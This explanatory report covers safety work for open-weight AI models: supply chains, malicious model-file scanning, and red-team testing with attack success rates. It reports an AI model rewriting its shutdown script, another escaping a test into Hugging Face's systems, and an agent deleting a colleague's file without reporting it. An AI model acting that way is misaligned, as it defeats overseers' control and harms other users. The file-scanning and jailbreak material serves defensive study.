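# Third-party safety and security providers for open-weight AI models

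## What open-weight models leave for others to secure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have released open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

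The developer of a closed model, meaning the organisation that trains and releases it, can test the model, filter its answers, watch for abuse and fix faults because every request passes through machines the developer controls. Once a model's weights are public, people can run copies on machines the developer doesn't control. Much of the safety work then falls to whoever runs each copy, or nobody does it. Some companies and nonprofits now offer to do this work. These third-party providers neither train the models nor use them in their own products. They scan model files, attack models to find weaknesses, supply filters and trace where a model came from.

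### Open weights and open source

Newspapers and companies often call open-weight models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the phrase an "imprecise but evocative shorthand", since developers don't usually publish the training data or the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source in science and software traditionally means that outsiders can see the code, data and methods and improve on them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, treats it as a separate category from open weights in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* ranks OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, as more open than Meta's Llama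 3 because they come with more components and fewer restrictions.

A team that has only the weights can run the model, probe it and study its internal activity, but it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or search the training data for anything an attacker planted there. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

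### From the developer to the user

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, mapped the path of an open model after an April 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub. The map has four main roles: providing a model, adapting it, hosting it and building an application on it.

DeepSeek trains a model and publishes the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The files go to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. The main hub, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A small software firm downloads the weights and trains them further on insurance documents. This further training, called fine-tuning, can add behaviours to a model and weaken or remove others, including safeguards. The firm uploads its version to the hub.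 A hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them, offers that version through an API. An insurer connects the API to its claims records and puts an assistant on its website. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own operations. The policyholder who types in a question is the user.

Five organisations have now handled the model. DeepSeek need not know that the insurer exists, and the insurer may know very little about what the software firm did to the weights. If the assistant starts giving out other customers' claim details, the fault could lie in the original model, the fine-tuning data, the hosting company's set-up or the insurer's own software. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy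 that would make failures easy to identify, isolate and correct, and that users often have limited sight of anything upstream of them.

Real chains are messier than this one. Partnership on AI stresses that steps can repeat, run in parallel or drop out, and that one company may fill several roles. The insurer could self-host, running the weights on its own machines instead of using the hosting company. A hosting company that runs the model can monitor its use, much as the developer of a closed model can, but with self-hosting only the deployer can do so.

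### How much traffic runs on open weights

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from applications to many different models. This was their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The data company Databricks, which also carries AI traffic for its customers, found that the share among enterprises was lower but rose steeply, from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

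The third company, OpenRouter, runs a marketplace through which software developers reach models from many suppliers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* reports that its traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight model developers on the marketplace are in China, and they account for 83% of its open-weight tokens, according to a Chinese-language summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026).

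Price explains much of the growth. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey puts the cost of running a GPT-4-class model at $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier, and Mozilla attributes the drop largely to open-weight releases. The Open Source Initiative also lists privacy, the ability to audit and modify a model, and control over how it runs. Still, Carey reports that enterprises struggle to get open models into production.

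Token shares are a poor guide to how many firms or people have switched, because AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, use far more tokens than people do. They reread their own work with each call. 凤凰网科技 reports that in October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried about 86,200 tokens, against roughly 3,500 for a request from an account that OpenRouter classed as human. A high token share may therefore reflect a modest number of busy agents on cheap models.

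A gateway or platform can count only the requests that pass through it, so if the insurer in the example ran the weights in its own data centre, its use would not appear in any of these figures. Self-hosting leaves the deployer with the most to secure, and nobody has a good count of how much of it there is.

### Who does which safety task

The table compares a closed model behind an API with an open-weight model that a deployer runs on its own machines.

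| Safety task | Closed model behind an API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The developer tests the model together with its filters | The developer may test the weights; the fine-tuner and the deployer have to test whatever they change or build |
| File security | The model file stays on the developer's servers | The hub may scan the file; the deployer decides whether to load it |
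| Misuse monitoring | The developer sees the requests and can suspend accounts | Only the deployer sees the requests |
| Filtering | The developer runs filters; the deployer may add more | The deployer installs filters or goes without |
| Patching | The developer updates the model or its filters for every customer | The developer can publish a new version; each deployer chooses whether to switch |
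| Incident response | The developer can examine logs and cut off access | The deployer investigates alone and may have to trace the fault back through the hub and the fine-tuner |

Deployers of open-weight models have to secure the model files before anything else, because some files can run hidden code as they load. Customers of closed models hardly face this risk, since they receive only the model's answers. Open-weight models are also harder to patch. A developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied, and no general process exists for getting a fix to everyone who has them.

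In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is only one behaviour in one developer's model. But a company that tried the model through DeepSeek's service and then downloaded the weights would be running it without those filters, and it would be noticeably less safe than what the company had tried.

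On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which approval for its hosted service no longer implies approval to release the weights. Before any open release, its staff will test the model without the service's safeguards, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. The tests will cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, staff will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval by an internal ethics committee. If it also reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin below its own red lines before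 releasing the weights.

That is a real change in pre-release testing, but outsiders will find it hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The committee draws its members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams and invites outside experts when it sees a need, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A deployer in a regulated field may well have to run or buy its own tests, and would need them in any case for a fine-tuned version, which DeepSeek's staff will not have seen.

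A developer's control over how people use a closed model can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code. They finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall recounts.

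Third parties can help least with monitoring misuse. Partnership on AI distinguishes misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor judgement. Providers in this market can reduce accidents by selling tests and filters to careless deployers, and they can protect deployers from outside attackers. They can do almost nothing to stop someone who downloads a model to write malware, because that person won't buy a test or a filter, and no one else sees the requests on a private machine. Testing before release can still inform the developer's decision whether to publish the weights, which is the last chance to keep them from such a person.

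### What developers disclose

Deployers usually can't rely on a developer's own safety results, because most developers don't publish them. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a review by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters reported on in October 2026. The review covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

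These figures cover only what the companies published, and they may have run tests privately. Some testing in China also happens outside the companies' launch documents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. SemiAnalysis also chose its sample by company and date, so the sample may include closed models and may count a minor variant the same as a flagship. The 3.6% is therefore not a rate for open-weight models specifically. For a deployer, though, an unpublished test is little better than no test, because it doesn't help them decide whether to load the model or what to guard against.

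Western developers also leave safety gaps. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of capabilities. They conclude that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

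### Who does the work instead

Security companies treat a model as software that an attacker could tamper with or exploit. HiddenLayer, an American firm, sells tools that scan model files and watch for attacks on models in use. Evaluation companies sell tests of how models behave. One of them, Gray Swan, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University and runs contests that award prizes to outsiders who get models to misbehave. Nonprofit evaluators do related work but focus more on what the public and policymakers need to know. METR, in California, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and has applied its methods to both open-weight and closed models. These groups overlap, and a company that sells tests may also sell filters.

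Makers of shared open tools publish benchmarks, scanners or filters for others to run. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains AILuminate, a benchmark that grades the safety of chat systems. Its trial version for Simplified Chinese assesses how a system responds to users who have harmful intentions but at most moderate knowledge. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a "system" may combine one or more models with guardrails, which are software checks on what goes into and comes out of a model. A system's good grade therefore doesn't show how safe the weights are on their own, and a deployer who downloads only the weights has to run the test again. MLCommons has anonymised the scores while the Chinese version is under development, so for now nobody can use them to choose between models.

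Government institutes outside this market test many of the same models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on agent security, CAISI ran its own tests, planting hostile instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether they could hijack an agent built on the model. Such an institute has no filter to sell, but it answers to one government. CAISI compared the Chinese model's results with those of closed American models, a comparison in which the US government has an obvious interest. CAICT has closer ties to the companies it tests, since it depends on the industry alliance to bring them in. The insurer can learn something about the base model from an institute's published findings, but it still needs a scanner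 to check whether the fine-tuned file on the hub is safe to open.

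## Scanning model files for malicious code

To use the fine-tuned model, the insurer has to load a file that a stranger uploaded, and some kinds of model file can run code on the machine that loads them. Hugging Face and several security companies scan uploads for malicious code. Their scanners catch real attacks, but also flag many harmless files and miss some harmful ones.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

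Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, uses it by default to save weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Most are routine, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the dangerous ones import a function from a Python library on the user's machine and call it with arguments from the file. Software libraries need these instructions to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands as soon as someone loads the file.

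In a small demonstration on the same page, the writer saves a one-sentence message to a friend as a pickle and adds an instruction that calls `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as code. When the friend loads the file, the message appears, but the machine also prints a taunt from the added code. A malicious model can likewise load normally and answer questions while running the added code, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

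Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, has no such instructions. A Safetensors file contains a header of at most 100 megabytes, followed by the blocks of numbers that the header describes. The loading software reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, but never imports or calls a function that the file names. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub, and in April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation so that no single company controls it, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

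Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. The insurer could refuse to load pickles, but it would then have to forgo some popular models unless their publishers also offer a Safetensors copy.

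A restricted loader opens a pickle file but blocks the import of any function outside an approved list. PyTorch includes one. Many harmless models use functions outside the list, however, and PyTorch's loader blocks 15% of the files on Hugging Face, according to *SafePickle* (2026). Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research loader that creates a separate list for each software library, still blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Most of the blocked models belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in images. A user whose model won't load can turn off PyTorch's restriction with a single setting, but the loader then no longer protects them from malicious imports.

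Model files that don't use pickle can also run malicious code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras and Skops, two tools whose documentation presented their loading methods as safer. Both describe a model in JSON, a plain-text format for data. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a file run any code its author chose. Both tools turned the text back into working Python functions without checking carefully enough which functions the file specified. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The maintainers have since fixed all six vulnerabilities.

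Safetensors avoids this problem by storing only weights, but the user still needs code that defines the model's structure. Digregorio and colleagues, who did not test Safetensors, point out that with weights-only formats in general, the user faces the same risk if that code comes from an untrusted source.

### From upload to label

According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the owner saves a change. One of its scanners, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, catches many ordinary kinds of malware but not attacks that use the instructions in pickle files. Hugging Face checks for those with PickleScan, which reads the instructions without running them and lists the functions that the file would import. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that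 users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. Cisco has also announced that its Foundation AI team will scan every public file uploaded to the hub.

The file then goes to outside companies. Protect AI, a security company, joined in October 2024 with a scanner called Guardian. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that Guardian treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog, a software supply-chain company, joined in March 2025. Its scanner instead extracts the code and looks for signs of malicious use, since code inside a model file is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on suspicious files, began showing its results on the hub in October 2025, each with a link to a full public report (VirusTotal,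 2025).

Hugging Face combines the verdicts into one label by taking the most severe. If any file in a repository is labeled unsafe, visitors see a warning until the owner removes the file. A scan can take a few minutes, so a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The insurer's staff should therefore treat a file with no badge as having no scan result.

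In 2025, with Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested this process by uploading seven harmful files and four harmless ones. The test covered ClamAV, PickleScan, Protect AI and JFrog, but not VirusTotal. Four of the harmful files were labeled "Unsafe" and two were labeled "Safe". The seventh never got a final label, because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue even after a second upload. Two of the four harmless files were also labeled "Unsafe".

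Taking the most severe verdict helped in one case, where only Protect AI caught the harmful file. It also means one scanner's false alarm is enough to mark a file as harmful. Both harmless files had a Lambda layer, a Keras feature that can hold custom code. The custom code did nothing, but JFrog reported it as malicious.

The two harmful files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the four scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model". Eleven files, most of them built to probe weak points, are far too few to give an error rate, and the vendors may have added support for Skops since. But the labelling is at fault as well as the scanners, because it gave files that no scanner could examine the same label as files that passed.

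Users seem to trust the labels. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts.

### Lists, code analysis and trial runs

The simplest scanners compare the functions in a file with a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, flags any file that uses a function on its forbidden list. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover every risky function in virtually every Python library. The firm therefore rebuilt its own scanner, Fickling, to flag any function that isn't on an approved list. PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

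Checking function names against a list is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores what a function is used for. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up part of an object by name. YOLO models use it to find their own detection routine, and an attacker can use it to find a function that runs system commands. A scanner that only checks names has to flag both uses or neither.

Some scanners therefore analyse what the code would do. JFrog's converts embedded code back into readable form and examines how it uses each function. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates the loading process:

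1. The model's usual software opens the file, so that DITTO analyses the same instructions that would run on a user's machine.
2. DITTO works through the instructions. It builds ordinary objects as normal, but when an instruction would import or call a function outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO records the call without making it.
3. It discards every step that has no bearing on the recorded calls. On average this cuts the record from 2,995 steps to 404.
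4. A language model, by default the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads what is left and judges whether the calls just rebuild the model or do something else.

In one malicious file, DITTO cut 258 steps to two, which showed a Python function running a string of code the attacker had supplied. A person can check two steps quickly, which helps when the language model is wrong. The method is slower than checking against a list, and by default it sends parts of the file to an outside company's API, which a firm with a confidential model may not want.

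The third approach is to run the model and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which loads a model in an isolated process, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as those to open files, start programs or connect to other computers. Loading an ordinary model can trigger thousands of these requests, so ModelShield traces each one to the operation that caused it. It then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. Reading a password file, for instance, doesn't count as an attack unless something harmful follows, such as sending the contents elsewhere.

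On a test set from PickleBall's developers, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of those just printed a message. Most of the other 14 needed missing software, were written for Windows or contained mistakes that stopped them from working. Ali and Case don't count any of the 37 as classification errors, because ModelShield flagged all the harmful behaviour it observed. A deployer might disagree. A file that prints a message from hidden code does no damage, but its author could have put any other code there, and few companies would knowingly load it.

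A trial run shows only what a model does during the test, and it takes time. ModelShield took 17.8 seconds per model on average, so a single copy can check about 4,850 models a day. Ali and Case recommend using it with scanners that read the file, which can find harmful code even if the code never runs.

### Error rates on test files

A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it misses. Coverage is the share of files it can scan. Qin and colleagues measured all three for four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files.

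| Scanner | Method | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | Approved list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Simulation and a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read, so they understate how many malicious files ModelScan missed. It labeled seven malicious files safe and could not scan another nine, so it failed to flag 16 of the 92, or 17%. Fickling's low false-negative rate is very little evidence that it can tell malicious files from safe ones, because it flagged nearly every file it read.

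DITTO did far better than the others, but its developers also built the benchmark, and about two thirds of the files came from their own earlier study of flaws in existing scanners. DITTO's results also depend heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek's model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. DeepSeek's model produced 20 false alarms over three runs, seven of which contradicted its own reasoning that the file was harmless. A company that buys such a scanner should ask which language model it uses and retest the scanner whenever the vendor changes the model.

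In the earlier study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 (25.1%) of 706 files that the researchers inspected by hand and found harmless. The sample was unusual because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the files and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". Those 21 were the only files labelled "unsafe" in the study's survey of popular repositories, so every "unsafe" label in the survey was a false alarm. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a valid result, had the milder label "caution". The researchers did not check these by hand, so the number of false alarms among them is unknown.

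Detection and false-alarm rates differ widely on other test files. On the PickleBall set, Ali and Case found that PickleScan wrongly flagged only 16 of 252 harmless models (6.3%). Fickling caught just two of the 84 malicious ones because it could not read PyTorch's archive files, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it caught almost all of theirs. The rates clearly depend heavily on the choice of files, and may also depend on how each team ran the tools and interpreted their output. The insurer would learn more from trying a scanner on the kinds of model it uses than from these published rates.

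### Malicious files on public hubs

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on Alibaba's hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Google's Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, or about 39 per 100,000 models there. They continued the scan until August 19 and found 105 more in another 224,164 Hugging Face models, or 47 per 100,000.

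In tests of other scanners on the 41, ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56% and Fickling 80%. ModelAudit, another scanner that reads files without running them, caught 93%. Hugging Face's scanning had fully flagged six of the 41 and partly flagged one.

These shares count only what ModelShield found, so its own score is necessarily 100%. The sample is also unusual. Thirty-one of the 41 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and one account uploaded nine of them. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield detected them. Most look like researchers' tests of the scanners, and some may come from people seeking the rewards Protect AI offers for reporting weaknesses in model files. Several repositories have "ModelScan" or "PickleScan" in their names. Files built to get past a particular scanner often do so, so the low scores don't mean that ModelScan would miss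 71% of ordinary malware.

Two of the 41 were real malware. One posed as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model and opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it, and it had 108 downloads after three days online. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. The other posed as a small fine-tuning file and sent information about the user's machine to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged that one, but it was still available in September 2026. The longer scan found two more real cases, including a fake Llama model that searched the user's command history for passwords and other credentials.

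ModelShield also missed some malicious files. Ali and Case ran the file-reading scanners on 10,000 of the models, and the scanners raised 565 alarms in total. Manual inspection confirmed eight, five of which ModelShield had caught. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The true number of malicious files is therefore probably somewhat above 39 per 100,000, though still very small.

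### How many alarms are real

When malicious files are this rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms).

If a scanner checked 100,000 files, 39 of them malicious, and caught all 39, PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.1% would produce about 25,090 false alarms. Only 0.16% of all alarms, or about one in 640, would be real. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would be about 700 false alarms, and 5.3% of all alarms, or one in 19, would be real.

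| | False-positive rate 25.1% | False-positive rate 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 39 | 39 |
| Harmless files flagged | about 25,090 | about 700 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.16% | 5.3% |

The example combines rates from different samples. The figure of 39 comes from ModelShield's scan of models in many formats, while the false-positive rates come from Qin and colleagues' tests on pickle-based files, many of them unusual. A scanner that flagged no Safetensors files would raise fewer false alarms across a whole hub than those rates suggest. The example also assumes that the scanner catches every malicious file, but PickleScan caught only 56% of ModelShield's 41 files.

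The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Doubling the number of malicious files would raise the shares only to about 0.3% and 10%. For half of all alarms to be real, a scanner could wrongly flag no more than one harmless file in about 2,560. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, eight of 565 alarms (1.4%) were real.

For a hub, this many false alarms means a lot of wasted work or ignored warnings. The insurer has an easier task because it may load only a few dozen models a year, so its staff can investigate each alarm or choose another model. False alarms are still a problem if staff get used to clicking past the warnings. A company that loads thousands of models automatically would have to block many harmless ones or pay for a more precise check of the models the first scanner flags.

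### Why vendors' counts are so much higher

Protect AI's own figures are much higher. By April 1, 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4% of the repositories, if each model has its own, and almost a hundred times the rate that ModelShield found a year later. The rates differ mainly because Protect AI counted files that could run code, regardless of intent, whereas Ali and Case counted models that they had confirmed as malicious. One file could also have several of Protect AI's issues. Ali and Case cite an earlier study that also looked for malicious code and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 13 per 100,000.

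Protect AI's rule is reasonable for a bank that wants no unexpected code on its machines, but it is misleading when readers assume that each of the 352,000 issues is a piece of malware.

JFrog (2025) criticised this kind of flagging when it joined the hub. It analysed every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had labelled "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of the labels were wrong. It also reported that over 28,000 models were labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog had a commercial reason to find fault with rival scanners, since its free scans also advertise its paid products. But the academic studies also found mostly false alarms. All 21 of the "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected were harmless, as were 557 of the 565 that Ali and Case's scanners flagged.

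JFrog's claims for its own scanner have less support. According to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, the company said it had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had flagged, but that was its own evaluation. JFrog also criticised other tools for flagging every Lambda layer without looking at the code inside. But in Digregorio and colleagues' test later that year, JFrog's scanner labelled both files with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe", a more severe label than Protect AI's "Suspicious".

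### What a "safe" label leaves out

A "safe" label on Hugging Face means only that no scanner reported a problem. The Skops test showed that a file can get this label even if a scanner couldn't read it. Scanners also look mainly for threats their makers already know about, so a file labeled "safe" today could be labeled "unsafe" after a scanner update.

The label covers only the files in the repository, not code that the user downloads separately to define the model's structure or another model that the first one fetches while loading. JFrog found a model on the hub that was labeled "safe" but loaded a second, malicious model. Malicious code can also run later. Nineteen of ModelShield's 41 malicious models did their harm only after loading, when something used the model or called a function it contained. JFrog says that GGUF files, which people often use to run language models on their own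 computers, can also carry code that runs when the model produces an answer. Whatever the label, deployers can limit the damage from all of these attacks by running unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no open internet connection.

The label also doesn't show who made the file. A digital signature can help with that, though a signed file can still be malicious.

File scanners look for harmful code, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Someone could fine-tune an insurer's claims model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase, or could weaken its safeguards by accident, and save the result as a Safetensors file. The file would contain no code for a scanner to find, so the insurer could discover the problem only by testing how the model behaves.

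## Testing how open-weight models behave

Outside evaluators test how a model behaves by giving it many questions and tasks. They choose which harms to look for, collect inputs that might produce them, run the model, grade its answers and calculate how often it failed. A choice at any of these steps can change the result by more than the difference between two models.

### How an evaluation works

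No test covers every harm, so evaluators first choose which harms to test for. The insurer, for example, would worry about leaked claim details and wrong advice about cover. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tests how models handle hazardous biology. Its BioTIER benchmark, described in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), sorts prompts into three tiers: the few topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and biology that everyone should have access to. SecureBio reports both the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign ones that it answers, because a model that refused every question would look safe but be useless to a biologist.

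Someone then has to write or collect the test items. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts. The security company Cisco draws prompts at random from its own database. Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gets many of its attacks from public contests, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. When the model works as an agent, each item is a task in a simulated workplace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

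Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish their test items. If they do, outsiders can check the items, but later models may be trained on them and could then score well because they have seen them before. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason, so readers have to trust that they are sensible.

The next step is to run the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. A careful evaluator therefore runs important items several times. They also record the exact version and settings, because settings can greatly affect the results. When Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems*, 88.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on.

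Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so a second language model usually grades them. In Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both wrote the attacks in the longer conversations and judged whether they had worked. Using one model for both made the assessment consistent, but a model that misunderstands some kind of harm will misunderstand it in both roles. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this setup made the assessment objective, but also warns in a disclaimer that the results may include false positives and false negatives.

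The grader's verdict also depends on how much of the output it reads. The cloud company Ubicloud found cases in which an open-weight model properly refused in its final answer but had already written the secret or the prohibited content in its reasoning. Standard benchmarks grade only the final answer, so they count these cases as passes. That is fair if nobody sees the reasoning, but a deployer who displays it to users would expose the content the model refused to give.

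Finally, the evaluator reports how uncertain the result is. If a share *p* of *n* independent attempts succeed, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

A rate of 13% on 1,024 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points either way. This margin covers only chance variation in which prompts the evaluator drew and how the model answered. It doesn't account for grading mistakes or for prompts unlike anything a real attacker would send. Running 25 tasks five times each also gives an evaluator less information than running 125 different tasks, because the repeats share each task's quirks.

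### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour. It means little without a definition of an attempt, which might be one message, one conversation or one task. In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and the grader judges one answer, while a multi-turn test lets the attacker continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies.

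Attackers can usually try again, so a low rate per attempt may give little protection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each then fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cisco tested eight open-weight models and found that single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate is 50% after five attempts, 75% after ten and 94% after twenty.

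The formula's assumption roughly holds for an attacker who draws a new prompt at random each time, but not for one who keeps resending the same prompt, because some prompts nearly always work on a given model and others almost never do. If 13% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, resending each one a hundred times would still succeed with only 13% of them.

The turns of a conversation are even less independent. Each answer depends on the earlier turns, and the attacker builds on what the model has just written. This can push the success rate above the formula's prediction, though a model may also refuse more often once the earlier turns reveal the attacker's aim. Cisco's results include gaps in both directions. Single prompts succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-4 6.4% of the time, so the formula predicts a success rate between 28% and 48% for five to ten attempts. In conversations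 of about that many turns, attackers succeeded 54.2% of the time. Against Google's small Gemma 3 model, 15.3% of single prompts succeeded, for which the formula predicts 56% to 81%, but only 25.9% of conversations did. Evaluators therefore have to run the conversations rather than calculate the result from single prompts.

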